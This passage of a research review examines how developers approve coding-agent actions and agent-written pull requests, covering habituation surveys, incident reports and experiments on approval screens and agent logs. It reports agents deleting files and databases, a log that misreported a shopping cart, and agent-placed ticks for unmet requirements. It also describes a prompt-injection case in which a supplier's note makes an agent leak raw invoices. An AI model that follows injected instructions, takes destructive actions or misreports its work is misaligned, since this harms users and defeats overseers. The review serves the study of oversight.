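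How often and how long people had used agents accounts for little of the difference. Heavier use could have explained it, because people who use agents all day hear about more incidents and also answer more prompts, which gives them more opportunity to become habituated. But when Wu and colleagues adjusted for both measures of use, and for how they had recruited participants, the odds ratio fell only slightly, from 3.02 to 2.76.

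But the adjustment was crude, because the survey did not measure how many prompts each developer answered. A developer who answers five prompts a day and one who answers 200 both count as daily users. If the number of prompts wears down attention, much of its effect could remain after the adjustment.

The direction of the relationship is also unclear. Developers who approve actions without reading them may know about incidents because they caused one. Wu and colleagues suggest that informed developers may instead have shifted their attention from prompts to watching the agent work, but did not test this. The result was also less certain among people recruited through social media than in the whole sample.

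The 65 developers on safety-critical systems, where failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported approving actions without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. They may rely on other protections, such as separate test systems. They may also use agents more, which the study adjusted for only when comparing knowledge of incidents.

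The survey makes it unlikely that developers approve prompts carelessly mainly because they don't know the risks, and it gives little support to campaigns that only tell them what can go wrong. A developer who knows that agents have deleted databases still has no reason to expect the next prompt to be dangerous. The survey does not show, however, that learning about incidents makes people careless. More concerned developers were more likely to take some precautions, such as removing sensitive details before giving text to the agent. A developer can take these steps once, without staying alert through hundreds of prompts.

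### How developers describe their reading

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked more directly how people read prompts. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 software practitioners in five countries, half of them senior. They used the findings to write a survey, which 115 people completed without pay. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permission, and the other eight said they had not noticed agents asking for it.

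Respondents could choose more than one description of how they handle prompts:

| Description | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the named file | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees gave familiarity as a reason. One had worried about permissions at first, but similar requests kept coming, and "after that, I stopped caring". The same person said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

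Many respondents read prompts selectively. In the survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in an isolated environment, where a mistake could do less damage. This is sensible when attention is limited, and it fits Herley's argument that effort should depend on the expected harm.

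One interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, informed developers were less careful on average, but this interviewee's experience shows that a warning can still affect an individual.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred that the agent ask every time. But people who want to be asked do not always review requests carefully. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) let people without software backgrounds set standing rules for an agent. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach they were asked about.

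### How far to trust these answers

The wording of a question may change how careful people appear. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of the 107 respondents said they read permission requests carefully, but 70.1% said in answer to another question that they pay close attention to permissions. At least 24 people therefore claimed close attention without saying that they read the requests carefully. They may have meant that they look closely only at risky requests, but the difference makes both figures poor estimates of how many people read their prompts.

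*Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?* (2017) compared survey answers about other security behaviours with six weeks of recorded behaviour from 122 people. The answers correlated with the recordings for only a few behaviours, mostly those that require a specific, regular action. Developers can therefore probably report how often they approve prompts more accurately than how carefully they read them, since pressing "yes" is a specific, regular action and reading closely is not.

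Professionals make similar errors. In *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022), 55 people who worked in IT said that how long ago a website's certificate had expired affected their trust in it, but only 36 of them had inspected the certificate.

An eye-tracking experiment shows that self-reports can be partly right. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners review four short files. Labels marked some sections as AI-generated, although people had written all of the code. Many participants said they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. They looked at it for longer, by up to 60% for a complex section, but the jumps their eyes made across it stayed the same length. The researchers treat short jumps as the sign of detailed reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without reading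 it more thoroughly.

That conclusion assumes that the length of eye movements is a good measure of thoroughness. The researchers did not measure whether people found more faults, and in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people had spent longer on the programs whose defects they fixed. Still, participants who reported reading more thoroughly had at most spent extra time. Participants also erred in the opposite direction. Those who said the label had not changed their approach still tended to look briefly at the labelled sections.

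Developers probably exaggerate how carefully they read approval prompts, because responsible developers are expected to read them carefully. The true share who do may therefore be well below 47.7%, and the share who have become less careful may be above a third. Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, but they were different people in an artificial setting, so the gap between 13.6% and 47.7% doesn't measure how much developers exaggerate.

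The survey by Wu and colleagues found no clear link between careful code review and careful approval, but inaccurate answers could have affected this result. People who like to appear careful would claim to be careful about both, which would create a link even if none existed. This possibility makes the lack of a clear link more convincing. But vague or mistaken answers would hide a real link, because some people in the "careful" group would not belong there. Recording how long developers look at each prompt and each diff would settle the question better than another survey.

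### Attention or competence

Both surveys suggest that inattention is a large part of the problem. The developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they skipped reading prompts because the requests were familiar, there were many of them, time was short or the environment was safe. None of these reasons is an inability to understand a command. Many careful code reviewers also approve actions without close review, although they presumably have at least some of the skill needed to judge a command.

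Developers' accounts are less useful for deciding whether their inattention is involuntary. Habituation happens unconsciously, so people cannot easily report it. They can report a decision to skim, but they may also explain an involuntary decline in attention as a choice afterwards, so a statement like "I stopped caring" could describe either.

Both surveys asked how closely people look at prompts, but neither measured how well they judge commands. A developer who reads every prompt but cannot recognise a dangerous one would count as careful. People also find it hard to judge their own understanding. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behave, yet 62.6% doubted whether agents do what they claim.

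Competence may also influence how much people read, because someone who can understand what they read gets more out of reading it. Latif, Raihan and colleagues surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), and 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. The share was 10% to 13% among people with up to seven years of programming experience and about half among those with more. However, the more experienced group had only 41 people, and the question was about code, not prompts.

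This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent act without manual approval, but the two results concern different kinds of experience. People may learn what a piece of code can do over years of programming, while they mainly learn from hundreds of sessions with an agent that it is usually right. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programming skill helped people find silent defects, but experience with agents made no detectable difference.

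Skill also matters because developers read selectively, and they can only give risky requests more attention if they recognise them at a glance. Nearly all of Salerno and colleagues' respondents (98.1%) were more willing to allow actions that only read data, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A developer who doesn't know that `cat ~/.aws/credentials` displays cloud keys may approve it as a harmless read and still honestly tell a researcher that they never give agents access to sensitive data.

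## Repeated approval of pull requests written by agents

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code that people can review before anyone merges it into the main version. Coding agents now write many pull requests. On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, a reviewer can approve the change, request changes, or comment without doing either (GitHub, *Pull request reviews*). A project can require an approval before anyone merges the change.

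The reviewer of a pull request judges finished work and can leave it for a day, run the code, ask questions or send it back. The team can usually undo a bad merge, although the fault may already have reached users. Reviewers are therefore under less pressure to answer quickly than people responding to approval prompts. If they still become less careful, the main reason is unlikely to be an interruption or an agent waiting for an answer.

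### A rise in approvals among 400 reviewers

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for such a decline in AIDev, a public dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in a paper of the same name. Its most detailed part covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests from 2,807 fairly popular projects, up to 1 August 2025. Yu and colleagues selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. Together they had submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

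Reviewers approved pull requests in 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of their records and 36.8% in the later half. When Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The approval rate rose more across the tenths (14.5 percentage points) than between the halves (6.7 points), mainly because the first and last tenths are the two ends of the same gradual trend.

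Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% less approving and 20% stayed the same. Half of the reviewers had submitted 17 reviews or fewer, so one extra approval could change a reviewer's approval rate in one half of their record by 12 points. The average change is therefore much more reliable than any one reviewer's.

These rates are percentages of reviews, and one pull request can receive several reviews. A reviewer who comments twice before approving a pull request has an approval rate of 33%, compared with 50% for one who comments once before approving. Comments without a decision fell from about 61% of reviews in the first tenth to about 52% in the last. Some of the rise in approvals may therefore reflect fewer rounds of discussion, with no change in which pull requests eventually pass.

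Reviewers also left fewer inline comments, which are remarks on particular lines of code. The average fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 in the later half. Yu and colleagues infer that pull requests waited longer in a queue and that reviewers spent less time inspecting them, but the records don't show how long anyone spent reading.

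The dataset's approval rate also leaves out merges by anyone who has become so trusting or so bored that they no longer review agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the agent-written pull requests in the same collection.

### Calendar time, size and human authors

Yu and colleagues conclude that approvals rose because reviewers gained experience, rather than because of something that changed for everyone during 2025. They fitted a separate model to each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from both the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. Experience had a positive effect for 65% of reviewers. The date had a positive effect for 46%, and the average effect of the date was close to zero.

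This check is weaker than it sounds, because a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together, and 17 reviews provide very little data for separating their effects. The paper gives no margin of error for either average. The problem is especially serious for OpenAI's Codex. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) reports that collection of Codex pull requests began only on 16 May 2025, so reviewers gained all their recorded experience with Codex within 11 weeks.

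Even a perfect separation would not rule out better code, because code can improve as a team gains experience as well as when the agent is updated. A developer who has given an agent 20 tasks may have learned which tasks it handles well and how to describe them. A colleague who reviews the results would then see better pull requests while also gaining experience as a reviewer.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether the changes had become smaller and therefore easier to approve. The median size did not fall over the months. But size doesn't measure quality, and it is only a rough guide to difficulty, since 60 lines of documentation are easier to judge than 60 lines of payment code.

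A third check used 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers gave approval in 30.7% of reviews of agents' work and 37.8% of reviews of people's work. By June, the approval rate was about 10 percentage points higher for agents' work than for people's. The rate for human work had fallen to 29.1%, while the rate for agents' work reached 41.7% in July. A general decline in standards would have raised both rates.

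This comparison is the most informative of the controls, but it uses monthly totals instead of following the same people, and only 728 reviewers appear in both sets. The mix of work may also have changed. If developers gave the simpler tasks to agents and kept the harder ones, approvals would rise for agents' pull requests and fall for people's without any change in the reviewers.

The rise also differed between agents, at 9.1 points for reviewers of GitHub Copilot (95% interval 5.8 to 12.3), 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex. The intervals for Devin and Codex both include zero. But among people who had reviewed more than one agent, the rises for these three agents were similar, at about 9 to 10 points each. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign that the reviewers changed, because one agent's improvement would have affected only its own pull requests. However, they note that all four agents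 in this comparison received updates during 2025, so all of them could have improved. The comparison also covers only 75 pairs of a reviewer and an agent.

### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval rates. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code deserves more trust, they may have approved more because of a growing backlog, or they may have become habituated. The researchers favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Those whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points left 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate hardly changed left about as many as before. In the researchers' view, reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more often but inspect just as thoroughly.

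This argument has two problems. First, a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. Second, reviewers with good reason to trust an author can sensibly spend less time checking that author's work. By Herley's calculation, inspection becomes less valuable as faults become rarer.

An invented example shows why approvals and comments cannot distinguish the explanations. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 pull requests in each period, approves every sound one, and comments only on those they reject:

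| | Earlier | Later, with better code | Later, with weaker review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty pull requests received | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Faulty ones rejected | 36 | 27 | 27 |
| Faulty ones approved | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Approval rate | 64% | 73% | 73% |

In both later cases, the approval rate rises by 9 points and the reviewer comments on 25% fewer pull requests. Slightly fewer faults get through if the code has improved, but more than three times as many do if review has weakened. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how many of the pull requests were faulty. Yu and colleagues had no measure of this, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

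Comment counts are also an uncertain measure of how closely reviewers inspect code. Duma and colleagues sorted 11,118 comments that people had left in discussions of agents' pull requests and classified 28% as instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error. The share was under 2% on human-written pull requests. If inline comments contain similar instructions, a reviewer may write fewer of them just because the agent needs fewer instructions.

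Yu and colleagues use the word "habituation" for reviewers who reduce their effort after repeated good experiences, which could also describe a sensible response to a reliable colleague. Habituation to warnings, however, is involuntary. It is less likely to develop with pull requests because they vary much more than warnings do, and a typical reviewer in this study saw 17 or fewer over weeks or months. The page layout and the "approve" button do stay the same, though.

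Reviewers could also have become more trusting without becoming careless. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. If that distrust is excessive, good experiences should reduce it. But stated distrust may not affect decisions much. The paper describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers judged proposed code changes labelled as written by either a person or an AI. The label made no detectable difference to which changes they accepted.

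### Evidence on the quality of agents' code

Later research on the same dataset offers some evidence that reviewers' trust in agents is justified. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) followed Python projects until November 2025 and divided each project's period of agent activity into four equal parts. The share of merged agent pull requests that they could link to a later bug fell significantly between the second and third parts. If reviewers had become careless while the quality of the code stayed the same, that share should have risen.

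The link to bugs is indirect, however. The researchers searched for later commits whose descriptions included words such as "fix" or "crash", then traced the repaired lines back to the changes that introduced them. There was also less time for bugs in recent changes to be found before the data ended, which could explain part of the fall.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found no significant change in the chance that a project would merge an agent's pull request, which stayed between 64% and 68%. This fits the idea that reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study needed fewer rounds of discussion but accepted about the same share of pull requests. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the projects and periods differ and people merge many pull requests without a review.

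Another measure of quality is how often developers later undo a change. Kraishan (2026) looked for signs of reversal within 90 days of merging in *Not All Agents Are Equal* and found them for 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 12.5% of Copilot's, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of those written by people. The difference between Copilot and people could easily be chance, so trusting Copilot about as much as a human author may have been reasonable. But the search could also pick up the reversal of a different change to the same file. The figures also don't show whether quality improved over time.

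Other evidence suggests that reviewers can trust an agent with a good record more than its work deserves. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 agent-written changes meant to make software faster. Projects that had never received a pull request from the agent accepted 37% of these changes, while projects that had already merged at least 20 from it accepted 70%. The tests and measurements that came with a change had no detectable effect on whether it was accepted.

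Qi and colleagues then ran 30 of the merged changes themselves. Of these, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of the claim, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In a separate set of 23 rejected changes, 6 delivered the claimed improvement. Projects may therefore have had some ability to pick the better changes, but Qi and colleagues chose the two sets differently, so the comparison is weak evidence. The figures on past merges also compare different projects, and a project that has merged 20 changes from an agent may have welcomed agents from the start.

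Reviewers trusted familiar authors before coding agents existed. Qi and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Tsay and colleagues of 659,501 pull requests, in which an author's previous contact with a project raised acceptance more than the presence of tests did. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, reports that a merge does not reliably reflect the quality of the code.

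Workload is another plausible explanation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026, the amount of code had grown while people left fewer review comments per line. An overloaded reviewer may comment less on each change without being habituated or especially trusting, though the study did not track individual reviewers. The longer waits in Yu and colleagues' data also suggest a backlog.

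Yu and colleagues argue that the cause of repeated approval makes no practical difference, because reviewers approve more with less scrutiny either way. They recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals. But the cause affects whether rotation is worthwhile. Rotation should help if reviewers have stopped looking. If their trust in an agent is justified, rotation replaces people who know the agent's typical mistakes with people who don't. If reviewers are overloaded, rotation doesn't reduce the work.

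### A second analysis of the same reviews

In September, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether reviewers' comments had become less informative as well as less frequent. The study analysed 10,104 inline comments by the same group of reviewers. Two of its four measures assessed how varied the vocabulary was. The third counted references to specific code, such as file names and line numbers, and the fourth recorded whether a comment contained a question, code or a proposed action such as renaming something.

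None of the four measures declined significantly with experience. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. In the June figures, the number of words per review had fallen from 18.6 to 13.5, but dividing by the number of comments gives about 18 words per comment at the beginning and 17 at the end. Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were about as long and specific as before.

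If reviewers had been reading every pull request superficially, their comments should have become vaguer or shorter. The comments did not, which weakens the claim that review became shallower. However, a reviewer might read one pull request carefully and approve the next three with little scrutiny, which would leave the remaining comments unchanged. Better code would produce the same pattern, so the result does not distinguish habituation from justified trust.

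Yu, Liu and Zhang also examined whether wording changes before approval does, which would make it a useful early warning. They divided the reviewers' experience into 50 steps and used a Granger test to check whether past changes in one series help to predict another better than the second series' own past does alone. Changes in approval predicted later changes in how often comments referred to specific code. The evidence that changes in these references predicted later changes in approval was weak and disappeared after correcting for the number of tests.

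Approval changed before wording did on only one of the wording measures. That measure had no overall downward trend, so the test concerns its fluctuations rather than a decline. The test also uses averages over many reviewers, so it can't show that any particular reviewer first approved more and then wrote differently.

When a language model represented the meaning of each comment as a list of numbers, individual reviewers' later comments did differ from their earlier ones. The difference was larger than randomly shuffling their comments would produce, but different people changed in different directions. Yu, Liu and Zhang propose measuring this change to monitor habituation. But a reviewer who moves to another part of the project will also write about different things, however carefully they read.

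The second analysis is not an independent replication, because it shares two authors with the first and uses the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews. Anything unusual about those people, projects or months would affect both analyses. The second paper's average approval rates per reviewer, 30.5% in the earlier half and 36.6% in the later, match figures in a footnote to the first paper. This confirms the arithmetic, but a replication would need different reviewers or a later period. The second paper's claims are also more cautious. It reports no clear direction in approval of human-written pull requests, where the first reported a decline, and calls the overall shift small.

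Yu, Liu and Zhang suggest that defect rates after merging would be the cleanest test of whether review gets worse. These rates would still have to be compared with the quality of the code before review, because improvements in the agents could hide a decline in the reviewers. A more direct test would be to take approved and rejected agent pull requests from the beginning and end of each reviewer's record, remove the dates and decisions, and have several experts who had not seen them before look for faults. If the original reviewers missed a larger share of the faults in the later pull requests, their reviewing got worse.

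## What the prompt shows the reviewer

The reviewer of a pull request can read every line that will change, but an approval prompt usually shows only a command, and the developer has to work out what it will do. If the text doesn't make that clear, even a rested, skilled and attentive developer can make a mistake.

### Reports of agents damaging files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a common nickname for bypass mode.) In 158 of them, an agent caused confirmed harm. The others demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness. The researchers analyzed 100 reports by hand to develop categories of causes, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

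User review contributed to 105 reports. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of them, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. These add up to 111, so six reports belong to both groups.

Uninformative prompts therefore contributed to 11% of all the reports and automatic approval to 28%. The 11% doesn't measure how often prompts mislead people, because the reports leave out harmful commands that users rejected and include users in bypass mode, who had no prompts to misread. Zhong and colleagues also argue that unhelpful prompts drive users to approve everything. If so, some of the 80 automatic-approval cases began with bad prompts, but we can't tell from the reports how many. Better prompts would also leave other causes in place, such as the model's own mistakes, which contributed to 168 reports, and weak safeguards in the surrounding program, which contributed to 218.

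### Commands whose text does not show their effect

One of the reports concerns a prompt for `python3 setup.py`. This command runs whatever code is in `setup.py`, a name developers often give to installation scripts, so approving it authorises everything in the file. The prompt shows none of that code, so rereading it would not help, and neither would a warning that changes its appearance. A developer could open the file, but it may start other scripts or a compiled program that people can't easily read. Even showing the code may not be enough. In Wauters's game, the log displayed what `npm run analyze` would do, and most players still approved it.

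A prompt can also hide a small change in a long command. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for the result. A line showing the old word and the new one would have been more informative to the user.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested how much a reviewer can learn from the text. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly destroyed a file, and paired each with a safe version that had the same request and command but ran harmless code. The reviewers were language models. One of them, TS-Guard, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the safe ones, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart (d′ = 0).

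The researchers' system, Caper, first runs the command in a copy of the workspace that has no network connection, then gives a reviewing model a list of what happened. With this list, the model blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the safe twins. Without it, the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, even when it predicted the effects from the command and the files involved. These percentages don't carry over to people, but people also can't distinguish two identical commands by their text alone.

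### Judging changes before they become permanent

Zhong and colleagues propose letting a command run and then judging what it did. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the computer's files. It stores the agent's changes separately and applies them to the real files only when the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of changed files and can return to an earlier state. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file, and the request names the file instead of the command.

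The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight and accepted the result in three. In one of those three, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which Claude Code took to be normal.

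In those three cases the original files were safe only because the changes were still waiting for the user's approval. A script answered the prompts instead of a person, so the test can't show whether a developer would have noticed the missing folder in the final list. When Caper's developers, Wu and colleagues, ran YoloFS on their 102 dangerous tasks with a different model, 35.3% still ended in harm.

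YoloFS also reduced the number of prompts. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 answers per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed nearly all the tasks either way. This count leaves out the final review, which could take longer than the prompts it replaces.

### Four versions of an approval screen

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval screens on people. The tasks involved email, shared documents and purchasing, not code. In the main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can see the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

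Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
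| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People with the fullest screens also rejected more safe requests, so some of the improvement could be due to suspicion rather than better judgment. Signal detection theory gives a rough way to separate the two. Its measure of how well people tell safe requests from unsafe ones, d′, rises from about 1.3 with the shortest screen to 1.8 with the last. People with the shortest screen caught 45% of the unsafe requests, and people with the last screen caught 76%. If the second group had rejected as few safe requests as the first, they would have caught about 65% of the unsafe ones. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from telling safe and unsafe requests apart, and the rest from a greater readiness to reject requests.

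Arranging the facts has a less certain benefit than supplying them. After statistical adjustment, people approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often with the last screen than with the plain log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. They decided about five seconds faster with the last screen. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two screens, so one sentence about the effect may be too short for such cases.

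The last screen took 17 seconds longer than the shortest. By Herley's calculation, if an accident takes 10 hours to repair, the last screen saves time overall when more than about one request in 650 is dangerous. This assumes that the gain would hold in real work, where dangers are rare and prompts keep coming. Twelve requests are too few to show whether people would start skimming the longer screens too. The statements on the last screen were always correct, but in a separate test the software that produces them detected only 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer who relies on such a statement has little protection when the software misses a violation.

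### Records of everything the agent did

Many agents also display a running record of their steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined whether such records help people find errors. They ran three studies on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

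In the first study, people used the existing display, which lists the plan, every action and summaries of both, next to screenshots. One task was to calculate what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. Another participant ordered a pizza and believed the log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and several looked only at the final answer.

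For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and asked people whether the agent's finished answers were correct. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots. They recognised the most, 65%, with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, together with the assumptions the agent had made. This display was also the slowest to use, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. Each display had its own tasks, so some may have had errors that were easier to spot.

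People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did". Others trusted an answer because the display showed evidence for it. A sensible sequence of steps doesn't show that each step worked, and a flowchart draws attention to the sequence. A coding agent's record could mislead in the same way, because "Run the tests, then clean up" is a sound plan even when the clean-up deletes the wrong folder.

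The third study compared the original display with a new one that linked the checklist to highlighted steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four per display, and half of the answers were wrong. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the original display and 37 with the new one. Based on the published averages, they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the improvement came entirely from accepting two more right answers.

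When people did find an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old, although the sample was so small that the difference could be due to chance. Confidence changed more, rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale among people who accepted a wrong answer. The researchers suspect the green ticks beside requirements caused this rise. They had placed the ticks according to the agent's own account, so a requirement could have a tick even if the agent hadn't met it.

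Hossain and colleagues tested screens that drew on recorded events instead of the agent's account, and people's confidence matched their accuracy better as the screens showed more. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the source of the information caused the different results, but developers seem to share the concern. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners, who doubted summaries written by agents and preferred evidence of what the agents had done.

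### Lapses that people do not notice

People do not always notice that their attention has slipped, so they may not know to take a break or look again. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without checking it. Some had skipped the check on purpose because little was at stake. Others realised only afterwards that they had not checked, usually when something had visibly gone wrong. One said of very busy times, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

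In the experiment, people who missed a defect had usually done some checking. Participants went beyond the required automatic checks in 65 of the 71 programs with a silent defect, but fixed only 28. Many of their tests could not have exposed the fault. For example, one program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the fault, but a charge followed by an equal refund did, because the resulting balance was not zero. In five cases, people produced a result that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

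The participants had some sense of their own effort. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the program they fixed. But they had no way to tell whether they had checked enough.

The closest thing to an intervention in the experiment was feedback, as it did not test a new display or a reminder. After three programs, every participant saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks addressed the program's requirements. Since everyone received the feedback, practice could explain the improvement equally well. Average confidence barely moved, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of five. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should point out which requirements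 the automatic checks leave untested, but nobody has yet measured whether that helps.

### Faster, more accurate or more confident

The clearest gains in speed come from displays that make a record easier to search. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about an agent's activity, such as how it had spent its time. With a display that separates kinds of activity, people took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an ordinary dashboard. Yan and colleagues also report better understanding and error diagnosis with a visual record of a coding agent's steps than with plain logs. Both displays help someone who already has a question, but a developer facing an approval prompt must first suspect a problem, which these experiments did not test.

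The best evidence suggests that people judge actions more accurately when the prompt includes the facts that decide the case: the exact target of the action, the limits the user set, and where the data came from. Adding these facts also made people slower. Confidence is a poor measure of a prompt's success, because in the third Magentic-UI study it rose most among people who were wrong. Tests of a new prompt should therefore count the dangerous actions that people still approve and the safe ones they reject.

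For a coding agent, the equivalent facts would be the files that a command will delete or the address it will contact. Some practitioners want this kind of information. Those in the study by Salerno and colleagues wanted to know whether they could undo an action and find out afterwards what had happened. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in transparency and user control. But no experiment here measured whether such a preview helps developers stop dangerous commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, inspecting diffs was only correlated with stricter approval. If a fuller prompt took developers 17 extra seconds, as it did Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, 50 prompts a day would add about 14 minutes, which is a good reason to design tools that show more at each prompt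 to ask less often.

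## Whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions

If developers have limited attention, fewer prompts should leave them more of it for each one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes approval fatigue to the repeated prompts that users must approve to keep the agent going. Michael and Roesner likewise warn that people who face too many prompts often grant more than they should.

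Direct evidence that fewer prompts improve decisions is scarcer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which sending reviewers only selected cases improved detection by about 15% over having them review everything, at the same low false-alarm rate. Hospitals have a similar problem with drug interaction and allergy warnings, which clinicians can override. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* cautions that reducing overrides would not necessarily reduce the wrong ones, because many overrides are correct. Likewise, a lower approval rate after a coding tool cuts its prompts would not necessarily mean that developers were making better decisions.

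### A model of a reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability depends on how many prompts they have already answered:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r(n) is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action after n earlier prompts, and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer stops every dangerous action for the first C prompts. After that, r(n) falls by two percentage points with each prompt until it reaches 20%, where it stays. With C = 25, r(n) is 50% after 50 prompts and 20% after 65.

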